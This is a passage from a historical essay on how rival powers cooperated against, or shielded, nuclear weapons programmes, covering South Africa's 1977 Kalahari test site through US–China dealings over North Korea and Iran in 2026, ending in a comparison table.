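Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, rejected dismantlement as "too much to ask". *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) quotes a note that Carter wrote on one of Brzezinski's memoranda. Carter's main aim was to prevent a test, and he wrote that if the South Africans had to lie about what they had been planning, the Americans should "let them save face".

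The note helps explain the second of the three assurances. American officials believed that the Kalahari site was probably for nuclear tests, yet they asked South Africa to state that it was not. A false denial did them little harm if it helped Vorster keep his promise about the future. An inspection would have shown what South Africa had been doing, but it might also have led Pretoria to break off the talks.

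Carter made his decisions by 6 September, and Brzezinski passed them to Vance (Brzezinski 1977, *South Africa*). The United States would urge South Africa to commit itself to the NPT immediately and to place Valindaba under IAEA safeguards in the meantime. Carter did not demand that South Africa dismantle the Kalahari site, but the United States would keep watching it and take any suspicious activity there very seriously. If South Africa met the conditions, the United States would supply low-enriched fuel for the two French-built reactors. It would not supply HEU on any terms for the time being.

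Pretoria was willing to talk about the NPT but wanted something in return. It complained that the United States was discriminating against it in supplying reactor fuel, according to a British note in *Pages 22-23 from FCO 452131* (2023). South Africa did not sign the treaty until 1991.

Washington never got a convincing explanation of the site either. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in South Africa to the Department of State* describes a later meeting with Brand Fourie, the senior official in the South African foreign ministry. A South African general had offered to explain the satellite photographs by marking them up. The Americans wanted to accept, because their experts could explain some of the structures only as equipment for nuclear testing. Fourie listened carefully but took no notes, and the meeting did not settle the matter.

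### Moscow's part

The warning came from the Soviet Union, but all the direct pressure on Pretoria came from the United States and its allies. White House officials told the *New York Times* that they had left Moscow out of the diplomacy because it had no relations with the South African government. Moscow also had no trade, loans or reactor fuel to withhold. Carter and Brezhnev exchanged several more messages after the first, and then the contact stopped.

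The British Foreign Office suspected that Moscow had timed its allegations deliberately. They came two weeks before the Lagos conference, where African governments would be looking for evidence of Western help to South Africa. A White House official judged the Soviet leaders more favourably, remarking that they could simply have denounced South Africa in public and blamed the West, although TASS had done both two days after Brezhnev's private message arrived.

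Moscow probably wanted both to stop the test and to embarrass the West. It gave Carter a largely accurate warning before going to the newspapers. Bidgood finds that senior Soviet officials kept working closely with the Americans in private while the Soviet press attacked the West. In the UN General Assembly in September, Gromyko, still foreign minister, refrained from emphasising American nuclear help to South Africa. James Leonard, an American ambassador to the UN, called his remarks "careful and moderate".

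The press campaign may even have increased the pressure on South Africa. Nye and his colleagues feared that if the United States did too little, people would believe the charge of complicity. They also thought Moscow could cause trouble at the UN at any time because its own satellites could watch the site. The Soviet accusations gave Western governments another reason to get a promise from Pretoria quickly and publish it.

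Both governments had something to lose by cooperating. The United States risked losing Vorster's help on Rhodesia and Namibia. Moscow gave Carter the chance to take credit for restraining South Africa just before a conference where the Soviet Union might have expected to gain at American expense. Officials on both sides had practice in this kind of cooperation from the London suppliers' talks.

### Who found the site first?

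Declassified documents show that the United States first photographed the Vastrap site on 4 July, more than a month before Brezhnev's message about it. In the usual account, a Soviet satellite passed over the site on 3 and 4 July, Moscow told Washington about it a month later, and an American satellite then confirmed the discovery. According to Bidgood, researchers were still trying to establish when American analysts had studied their 4 July pictures and why both countries had photographed the site at the same time.

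According to the excerpt published by the History News Network, the Americans seem to have had similar photographs but told London nothing until after Brezhnev's letter arrived. This suggests that if Washington had understood the pictures in July, it hid the site from its closest ally.

Judging from Christopher's papers, the simpler and most likely explanation is that nobody had yet examined the July pictures, or that an analyst had looked at them without recognising what they showed. On 8 August Christopher told Carter in a secret memorandum that there was no evidence of a site, and he had no reason to mislead his own president. Two days later he wanted to ask Moscow where the site was. The intelligence agencies may also have known something they had not told the State Department.

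Washington told Britain promptly after reaching its own conclusion. Vance telephoned the British foreign secretary, David Owen, and on 14 August had the American ambassador in London show Owen the letter to France.

It is less clear how Moscow knew where to look. A Soviet spy in the South African navy may have reported the site, and Bidgood thinks Moscow probably put him at risk by passing on the discovery. Soviet officials do not seem to have acknowledged any source except their national technical means. In 1977 an American intelligence official credited new high-resolution cameras from the Carl Zeiss works in Jena, East Germany. Better cameras would explain how Soviet analysts recognised the shafts, but not why the satellite was photographing that part of the Kalahari. A tip from the spy would explain that, though nobody has published proof that he gave one.

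The Livermore analysts also raised the possibility that the South Africans "may well have wanted the site to be discovered". Security around the site as a whole was light, and Pretoria might have hoped that a visible test site would make the West take its fears more seriously. But the South Africans had put a screen around the tower, and when foreign governments asked about the site, they denied its purpose and gave up the test without first seeking anything in return. Carelessness, or confidence that nobody was watching such a remote place, seems a better explanation.

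Botha later recalled that the American ambassador had shown him ten to twelve photographs of the site, which he believed a Soviet satellite had taken. He was probably wrong about the source, because the United States had its own pictures by then and American officials told both the French and the South Africans that the American evidence was independent.

### What South Africa gave up

South Africa cancelled the test and ordered the site dismantled, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Bidgood counts the episode as a success for superpower cooperation, although she acknowledges that it did not keep South Africa from acquiring nuclear weapons.

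South Africa had no highly enriched uranium of its own in August 1977, so it could not have set off a nuclear explosion unless another country had supplied the material. The pressure therefore had the immediate effect of stopping a rehearsal. It probably also prevented a later real test, since American intelligence agencies believed that South Africa intended to conduct one eventually.

Giving up the test hindered South Africa less than it would have hindered most countries, because it was developing a gun-type bomb, which is simple enough for engineers to trust without a full-scale test. The United States had dropped an untested one on Hiroshima. In 1963 the CIA had doubted that any government would stockpile untested weapons of its own design, but South Africa built six gun-type bombs in the 1980s, despite its promise to Carter and the arms embargo that the UN Security Council imposed in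 November 1977.

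## South Africa's bombs, and the countries that were shielded, 1978–1991

Despite its promise of August 1977, South Africa built six bombs and part of a seventh, using HEU that Valindaba began to produce in 1978. By Richelson's summary, American intelligence agencies had judged in August 1977 that outsiders could delay South Africa's entry into the nuclear club but could not prevent it.

The agencies understood South Africa's leaders better than its bomb programme. Eight months after the discovery of the Kalahari site, they admitted in the CIA's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain" what the country was doing. They had to infer the purpose of the Valindaba enrichment plant from its size, which was much larger than a trial of the process required but too small to fuel even one of the French power reactors being built at Koeberg,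 near Cape Town. They concluded that its designers had wanted HEU, but could not tell whether it had made any. South Africa seemed to have changed its plans for the test site in late 1977, though the capped holes were still deep enough for a small explosion. The analysts correctly expected South Africa to stockpile HEU and keep designing weapons "without necessarily intending to test them".

### Production in secret

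According to the Nuclear Museum, the state arms company Armscor took over the weapons programme from the atomic energy authority after the cancelled test. From 1979 the bomb-makers worked at Advena, a secret site 25 kilometres west of Pretoria, while Valindaba supplied the uranium. The historian van Wyk notes that Armscor finished its fourth bomb only in August 1987 because it kept refining the design for reliability, safety and delivery.

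The UN arms embargo of November 1977 barely hindered this work, since South Africa had its own uranium, enrichment plant and bomb design. Nuclear export limits had more effect, but mainly on the civilian programme. South Africa wanted to build a large commercial enrichment plant but could not find a foreign supplier for the roughly 100 special compressors it needed. In February 1978 it settled for a simpler plant next to Valindaba. The CIA thought the simpler plant might improve South Africa's ability to enrich uranium to high levels.

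Outside pressure may also have strengthened South Africa's reasons for wanting a bomb. In a 1977 defence paper, the government wrote that it could not count on any ally in wartime. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, the government adopted a three-stage deterrence strategy the next year because it feared that Soviet-backed forces would invade South Africa or Namibia. It would first deny having the bomb, then reveal it privately to Western governments if the threat grew, and finally test one openly. The aim was to make Washington intervene on South Africa's side. Rabinowitz, in *Interview with former South African Foreign Minister R.F. "Pik" Botha*, cites an argument that the American alarm of 1977 gave South African leaders reason to think the strategy would work.

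But F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. If he was right, the pressure of 1977 cannot have been the original motive. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government officially changed the programme's purpose only later. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records both versions.

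### Reagan's understanding with Pretoria

President Carter had blocked American fuel for Koeberg because South Africa would not join the NPT, and Washington was pressing France not to supply it either. On 15 May 1981 Pik Botha, still foreign minister, asked President Ronald Reagan to lift the pressure on France. In return he promised that South Africa would never test a bomb without telling Washington first, whereas Carter had demanded no tests at all.

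In 1982 the State Department approved a deal in which South Africa exchanged its enriched uranium in the United States for uranium in France, and the first Koeberg reactor started up in 1984. Botha believed his promise had won Reagan over, and Rabinowitz thinks the promise probably helped. But American officials had suggested French fuel to the South Africans two months before the meeting, and the American summary of Botha's visit does not mention the promise.

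In the late 1980s engineers reopened a shaft at the Kalahari site. Pik Botha recalled a meeting in about 1988 at which Armscor officials asked to carry out a test. He objected that South Africa could not test without telling the Americans, and threatened to resign. President P. W. Botha, who was no relation, supported him. Nobody has published a second account of this meeting. If Pik Botha remembered it correctly, concern about Washington's reaction still prevented a test eleven years after the first one was called off, but it had not stopped South Africa from building bombs.

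### Why South Africa gave up its bombs

De Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office, and in late 1989 the government ordered the enrichment plant closed. Technicians took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, according to South African History Online, although The Independent reported at the time that they had finished early in 1990. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the six bombs until 24 March 1993. American agencies argued over whether South Africa had declared all its HEU to the IAEA, but no evidence of deception has emerged since.

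The end of the regional war removed the main reason South Africa had given for the bomb. In 1988 the United States mediated, and the Soviet Union supported, a settlement under which Cuban troops left Angola and Namibia became independent. Van Wyk emphasises the Soviet withdrawal of support from the region, which fits the date of de Klerk's decision better than the dissolution of the Soviet Union does. NTI also lists the dissolution among the causes, but it came two years after the decision.

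De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid, and he did not want to enter those talks with the "baggage of nuclear weapons", according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme*. The government may also have had a less generous motive. It destroyed about 12,000 documents on the programme, which some later described as an attempt to keep any successor government from rebuilding the bomb.

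Outside pressure contributed more slowly. The US Congress imposed broad economic sanctions in 1986, and in September 1988 both superpowers urged South Africa to sign the NPT. Isolation made disarmament more attractive, because disarming offered a way back into the world economy. But South Africa had built most of its bombs under such pressure, and gave them up only when the war was ending and its leaders had decided to share power. The superpowers probably did more to disarm South Africa by helping to settle the war than through their efforts against its nuclear programme.

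### Israel and the flash of September 1979

Unlike South Africa, Israel had a superpower protecting its nuclear programme. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding on nuclear ambiguity, Israel's practice of neither confirming nor denying that it has the bomb. In 1977 American officials suspected that Israel was helping South Africa with nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied it but evaded questions about other nuclear cooperation. According to *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016), President Carter decided that "we shouldn't push" the matter any further for the time being.

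On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such a flash, and more than forty earlier signals of this kind had come from tests. That day Carter wrote in his diary that the flash was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

A panel of scientists working for the CIA found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. The US Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings from the same day and traced them to the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory in the southern Indian Ocean. Jack Varona, a Pentagon intelligence official, said the sounds were of a kind unique to nuclear explosions at sea.

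Other evidence cast doubt on a nuclear explosion. Air force planes found no radioactive debris, earthquake records were inconclusive, and the flash had some unusual features. The satellite was also more than two years past its design life. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, concluded that the satellite had probably seen sunlight reflected from a small meteoroid or a piece of space debris. Varona called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations".

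Burr and Cohen believe the flash came from a nuclear test, most likely Israeli, possibly with South African help. American nuclear intelligence specialists thought South Africa lacked the skill to make such a small explosion. The sound recordings make a test more likely than a meteoroid, but nobody has explained the absence of fallout. The naval laboratory's full report was still secret in 2016.

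Carter had strong reasons not to find Israel responsible. Six months earlier he had hosted the signing of the Egypt–Israel peace treaty, which an accusation could have wrecked. An Israeli test would also have broken the Limited Test Ban Treaty and raised the question of American sanctions. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, limited Ruina's panel to technical questions, such as whether the signal had a natural cause. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, recalled a State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a nuclear test.

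In February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test, but he did not publicly accuse Israel. In 1977, by contrast, he had confronted South Africa within days of confirming the Soviet report. An American discussion paper of October 1979 discussed whether to inform Moscow about the flash and how to approach Pretoria.

The United States also protected Israel at the IAEA. In 1981, after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, some members tried to suspend it from the agency. That December, Secretary of State Alexander Haig complained of "politicization" in a cable to Moscow, now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* file on the Soviet Union. Israel kept its arsenal and never joined the NPT.

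### India and its Soviet patron

The Soviet Union also protected India, though less openly. *The Main Drivers of Soviet Foreign Policy Towards India, 1955–1991* (2024) attributes Soviet interest in India to rivalry with the United States, the quarrel with China and the hope of spreading communism in India. If Moscow had confronted India over its nuclear programme, it could have weakened a useful friendship.

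Moscow made no official comment on India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion of 1974. It did not want to condemn India, but it could not defend the test without contradicting its long-standing argument that peaceful and military nuclear explosives were essentially the same. Hungarian diplomats reported that Moscow had known about the test in advance and "applied strong pressure" to stop it. American diplomats had no evidence that Moscow had known in advance, but believed it had lobbied hard for India to sign the NPT. Orlov and Semenov (2021) bring these accounts together in *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*.

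Moscow also helped India at the United Nations, where Pakistan regularly proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia. According to Topychkanov's *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia* (2025), the Soviet Union voted for a rival Indian draft in 1974 and abstained on Pakistan's drafts until 1991. Haig complained in 1981 that the Soviets had been unwilling to put political pressure on India.

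Soviet officials did not want India to build a bomb. In 1987 a Soviet diplomat in Delhi told allied embassies that India was almost certain to cross the nuclear threshold. He feared that Pakistan, Israel and South Africa would then arm openly, and that the West would accuse Moscow of having helped India. Yet in November 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to build a nuclear power station in India. Ten years earlier Moscow had wanted every buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants, which India still refused to do.

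In 1987 the Indian journalist Amalendu Das Gupta predicted that if India produced a bomb, the Americans would be angry and the Russians "unhappy". Szalontai (2011) uses the remark in *The Elephant in the Room* to sum up the Soviet attitude. India kept its nuclear option open and tested weapons in 1998.

### Pakistan before and after Afghanistan

The United States pressed Pakistan hard for nearly three years. In January 1979 the American ambassador apparently confronted Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with satellite photographs of the secret centrifuge plant at Kahuta. In March Warren Christopher spoke to Zia so bluntly that Pakistan's foreign minister called it an "ultimatum". Washington cut off aid in April because of the enrichment programme.

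These efforts were failing well before the end of the year, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). State Department officials rated the efforts' prospects as "poor". They proposed that both India and Pakistan restrain their nuclear work, but neither country accepted. The Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, said that if Pakistan was ready to test a bomb, he would act at once "to smash it". In November, Gerard Smith asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a harder line with Pakistan and found "little enthusiasm".

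After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington needed Pakistan, Afghanistan's neighbour. Carter offered $400 million in assistance. Zia called this "peanuts" and asked for more, and for a guarantee against an Indian attack. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now thought Washington was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability". Reagan later reached an understanding with Pakistan about nuclear tests. Rabinowitz compares it to his deal with South Africa and traces it back to the 1969 understanding with Israel.

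American policy was not working even before the invasion. After the invasion, Pakistan no longer had to choose between American aid and the bomb, so nobody can know whether a longer cut-off would have changed Zia's mind. Pakistan continued its programme and, like India, tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### What the regular consultations could do

The superpowers continued their regular consultations on non-proliferation through the invasion of Afghanistan and the dispute over new missiles in Europe. In the early 1980s Gromyko told close associates that non-proliferation was the only "silk thread" still connecting the two countries, according to Russian sources that Orlov and Semenov cite.

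In the early Reagan years the meetings were less regular than the six-monthly schedule Potter and Bidgood describe. Soviet officials made detailed proposals in Vienna in February 1981 and later complained that Washington was slow to answer. Haig told his ambassador that December to stress the importance of cooperation. A new series of talks began in December 1982, and The Press' *U.S.-Russia for N-talks* (1984) reported that the fourth round would open in Moscow in November 1984. By then all other Soviet–American negotiations on nuclear weapons had been suspended for nearly a year.

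The two governments worked best on rules that applied to everyone. Both wanted stronger IAEA inspections and resisted demands from developing countries for freer access to nuclear technology. Washington proposed that the 1982 meeting cover safeguards, plutonium storage, the trigger list and controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Pakistan had exploited the gap in controls on such goods. The two governments still sometimes disagreed about general rules. Moscow wanted to revive the London suppliers' group, but Washington feared that developing countries would accuse it of discrimination.

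The talks also let each government ask the other to restrain its clients. Haig wanted Moscow to limit its nuclear help to Libya, take back used HEU fuel from a Libyan research reactor and persuade Cuba to join Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons. He expected the Soviets to raise Israel, Pakistan and South Africa in return, and told his ambassador to reply that Washington was seeking safeguards on all plants in those countries and was not supplying them with nuclear goods.

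But the talks gave neither government a reason to risk an important friendship. Haig acknowledged that Soviet and American interests diverged over "problem country" cases. Washington's proposed agenda for 1982 listed no individual countries. In 1984 the countries expected to come up included Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, none of which was a close client of either superpower.

The United States also had more to lose than the Soviet Union by pressing other countries. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1982 that proliferation caused difficulties for the United States with nearly every country of concern, because it had more alliances and trade at stake. They expected the Soviet Union to exploit this.

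In 1990 Gorbachev and President George Bush jointly endorsed regional efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, South Asia and southern Africa. South Africa joined the NPT the following year, while Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside it.

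## The United States and China on North Korea and Iran, 1991–2026

China, which had once called the NPT anti-Chinese collusion, joined the treaty in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up. Since then it has often been in the position Moscow was in with India. It does not want more countries to have the bomb, but it protects some of the countries Washington most wants to stop. China is the patron of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and a close partner of Iran, which has a large stock of enriched uranium.

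### From critic to member

China could join the NPT without giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. Joining also helped China's reputation. Western governments had kept their distance since the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and in 1991 France had said it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty.

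China's nuclear exports were a harder test of its cooperation with the United States. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later wrote that China had given Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which support the spinning rotors of centrifuges. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help any nuclear plant without international safeguards.

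In October 1997 China, which had already dropped the sale of a uranium conversion plant to Iran, promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear projects there. In return, President Bill Clinton cleared the way for American companies to sell China reactors, which a 1985 agreement had allowed in principle.

China joined the Zangger Committee in the same month and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. But it kept building reactors in Pakistan, which refuses the full-scope safeguards that the group requires, and argued that it had agreed to build them before joining.

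### Talks and sanctions on North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it threatened to leave the treaty. China abstained when the Security Council urged North Korea to stay, and left the bargaining to Washington. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which no other country has done.

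China then took the lead, hosting the Six-Party Talks from August 2003 with the United States, the two Koreas, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and programmes. It tested a bomb a year later, but the talks resumed, and in 2007 it shut down its plutonium reactor. The six governments could not agree on how to verify what else it had, and they last met in December 2008.

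China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. American and Chinese diplomats usually settled the text between themselves before the rest of the Security Council saw it, much as Foster and Roshchin had done in Geneva. The first resolutions covered weapons, nuclear goods and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017, when North Korea carried out three more nuclear tests and launched its first intercontinental missiles, the Council banned most of its exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. The Council also capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, but China would not agree to cut off crude oil.

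Most of North Korea's trade crosses the Chinese border or passes through Chinese waters, so the sanctions depended on Chinese enforcement. Trade fell steeply in 2018, which suggests that Beijing could enforce the sanctions when it wanted to. But the UN's panel of experts kept reporting that ships were transferring coal and oil at sea, often near the Chinese coast. Many North Korean labourers also stayed in China after December 2019, the deadline for sending them home.

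Cooperation in the Council ended on 26 May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the oil limits after new missile tests. The other thirteen members voted for it. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts, and China abstained. The sanctions remain in force, but no UN experts have monitored them since the end of April 2024.

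### Why Beijing puts stability first

Chinese officials have long summed up their aims in Korea as no war, no chaos and no nuclear weapons, usually in that order. If the North Korean state collapsed, refugees could cross into China, and American troops might move up to its border. China sent its army into Korea in 1950 to keep American troops away from that border.

China can put heavy pressure on North Korea because it accounted for 98 per cent of the country's official foreign trade in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). But an embargo severe enough to threaten Kim Jong Un's rule might also cause the collapse that Beijing fears, while a milder one leaves him able to pay for both his government and his weapons. A friendly state on its border also became more valuable to China as its relations with Washington worsened.

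Beijing now seldom mentions the third aim. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that he and President Xi Jinping had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". Davenport points out in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) that Chinese statements did not confirm this.

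Xi visited Pyongyang in June, and Kim paid a state visit to Beijing in December. Xi promised closer economic ties and recalled the 65th anniversary of the two countries' alliance treaty, according to *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Korea Times noted in *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) that neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme. The newsletter Global Rift's *Kim's Beijing Visit Shows China Has Stopped Talking Denuclearization* (2026) counts the Beijing summit as the third in a row without the word "denuclearization", and infers that China is coming to accept a nuclear North Korea.

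That inference is reasonable, but silence at a state visit is weak evidence about policy. Trade will be better evidence. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the "real test" is whether China goes ahead with economic projects that UN sanctions restrict.

### Iran: from shared sanctions to none

Beijing at first treated Iran similarly. Between 2006 and 2010 it voted for four rounds of UN sanctions over Iran's refusal to stop enriching uranium, after helping to delay and soften them. None of the four banned the sale of Iranian oil, which China was buying. Russia also voted for the sanctions, and *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021) includes the 2010 resolution among its cases of US–Russian cooperation.

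In 2015 the United States, China and four other powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with Iran. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. China and the United States jointly led the group that was to redesign Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak so that it would produce far less plutonium, one of the two materials Iran could have used to make a bomb.

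The agreement also included a "snapback" procedure to prevent China or Russia from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a party reported a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and a Western power could veto that vote.

Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and China became the main buyer of its oil. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants. That August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback.

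China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected on 26 September by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records the debate. China's delegate said the proposal was "not about picking sides" and called on Washington to rule out further strikes. The French delegate replied that Iran would not even be open about where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further.

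Most Council members hold that the sanctions returned the next day. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the Chinese, Iranian and Russian envoys (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) argued that the Europeans had broken the agreement themselves and so could not invoke it, and that the Council's role in the matter had expired. The three governments also told the IAEA that its mandate to report on Iran under the 2015 resolution was over, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 October 2025* (2025).

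China and Russia have since kept the Council from supervising the sanctions. The sanctions committee decides by consensus, and the two countries opposed all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel and objected to its draft reports, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Dawn's *US clashes with Russia and China at UN over Iran* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said they were doing this "because they want to protect their partner, Iran". In September the committee still had no chair. Britain's ambassador said that Iran had not let inspectors into its nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

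### The war of 2026 and the summits

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), a ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. The memorandum gave them until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions, but they missed that deadline.

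China stayed out of the fighting but did not abandon Iran. AsiaOne's *Trump warns Xi over Chinese support for Iran, receives assurances* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Iran was expecting up to 400 Chinese-made launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and was bartering oil for Chinese goods to avoid sanctions. When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump told him that support for Iran was "totally unacceptable". The American ambassador to China said Beijing had given assurances that it was not providing any, but a senior Iranian official said China had promised Tehran not to limit economic, political or military ties under American pressure. Each official had a reason to give his version, and Xi has not commented publicly.

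The two governments agreed on one sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which also lists a channel for AI incidents, records that both leaders think Iran "should honor its commitment to not developing nuclear weapons". The White House published a similar statement, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In May, only Washington had claimed an agreement on Iran. The Chinese list does not mention North Korea.

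But Iran would concede very little by accepting the sentence, because its government already says that it rejects nuclear weapons. The sentence does not cover enrichment, the uranium stockpile or inspections, the issues on which Washington and Tehran disagree. Beijing could therefore endorse it without asking its partner for any concession. In his talks with Trump, Xi supported a return to the memorandum and a comprehensive agreement that would include the nuclear issue, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges U.S., Iran to get back on track with negotiations* (2026).

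Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three promised a dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable. They also did not mention the war in Iran. Before the meeting, Trump had called cooperation against proliferation vital and added, "That's what we're doing in Iran", according to ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026).

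The conflict with Iran has become "a frozen war of rival blockades" (Croucher 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). In November the head of Iran's security council repeated that enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that diplomacy was still possible and that Iran was better prepared for war than before.

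### Comparison with the Cold War

China has gone further against a client than either superpower did. For eleven years it voted for UN sanctions against the nuclear programme of North Korea, its only treaty ally. Neither Washington nor Moscow voted for such sanctions on a client of its own. Moscow would not publicly criticise India's test, and Washington protected Israel at the IAEA. The NPT made China's votes easier. Kennedy had no such treaty to cite against China in 1963, but North Korea and Iran had both joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, so inspectors could report violations and China could present its votes as support for a treaty.

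These programmes were also harder to stop than those of the Cold War. South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976, before it had any plutonium for a bomb, and the United States could offer it protection in place of one. By the early 1990s, a decade before China hosted the talks, American intelligence believed that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The attacks on Iran, which had no bomb, have probably also convinced Kim that he should keep his weapons.

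The United States and China have had no equivalent of the regular Soviet–American consultations on non-proliferation. In July 2024, according to Davenport, China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The United States has also carried out preventive strikes on Iran, a partner of its rival China, with no sign that China had agreed. In 1964 it had decided against doing the same to China. China had no treaty obligation to defend Iran and did not try to, but it did not acquiesce either, if the reports of missile launchers are right. An attack on North Korea would be far more dangerous, because China has promised to defend it and Kim could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

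The patron problem therefore recurs, and Russia makes it worse because North Korea, unlike South Korea in the 1970s, has a second patron. Kim has sent Russia soldiers and weapons for its war in Ukraine, probably in return for economic and military help, and ABC News reports that this has given him more leverage with Beijing. Russia could not easily replace Chinese trade, but it could reduce the effect of a Chinese embargo, and it already protects him from new UN sanctions with its veto.

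## Explanations of when rivals act together

For eleven years China voted for sanctions on its ally North Korea, and the United States protected Israel from suspension at the IAEA. Scholars have proposed several explanations for why rivals act together against some nuclear programmes and shield others. Most of these scholars had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, so the Chinese cases are a useful check on their explanations.

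### Eleven cases compared

For each target, the table lists the power that protected it, what one rival wanted from the other, what the two then did, and what happened to the programme.

| Target | Patron | What was asked | What was done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China, 1963–64** | Soviet Union, on bad terms | Washington: Soviet action, or acceptance of American action | Moscow declined | Tested in October 1964 |
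| **West Germany, 1963–68** | United States | Moscow: no share in nuclear weapons | Washington dropped the MLF; the two wrote the NPT | Signed in 1969; no bomb |
| **China, 1969** | None in practice | Moscow: American reaction to a strike | Washington stayed neutral | Kept its bomb; agreed to border talks |
| **South Korea, 1974–76** | United States | Washington: common export rules | Both backed the rules; Washington pressed Seoul | Gave up the French plant |
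| **Brazil, 1975–77** | None; American sphere of influence | Washington: the same rules | Each objected separately to West Germany's sale | Kept the contract; ended its weapons work later, with Argentina |
| **South Africa, 1977** | None | Moscow: Western pressure to stop a test | Washington and its allies pressed Pretoria | Cancelled the test; later built six bombs |
| **Israel, 1969–81** | United States | Little on record | Washington shielded it | Kept its arsenal |
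| **India, 1974–88** | Soviet Union | Washington: political pressure | Moscow lobbied privately at most | Tested weapons in 1998 |
| **Pakistan, 1979–90** | United States | Little on record | Washington cut off aid, then offered more | Tested weapons in 1998 |
| **North Korea, 1993–2026** | China | Washington: talks and sanctions | China backed sanctions until 2017, then vetoed more | Built an arsenal |
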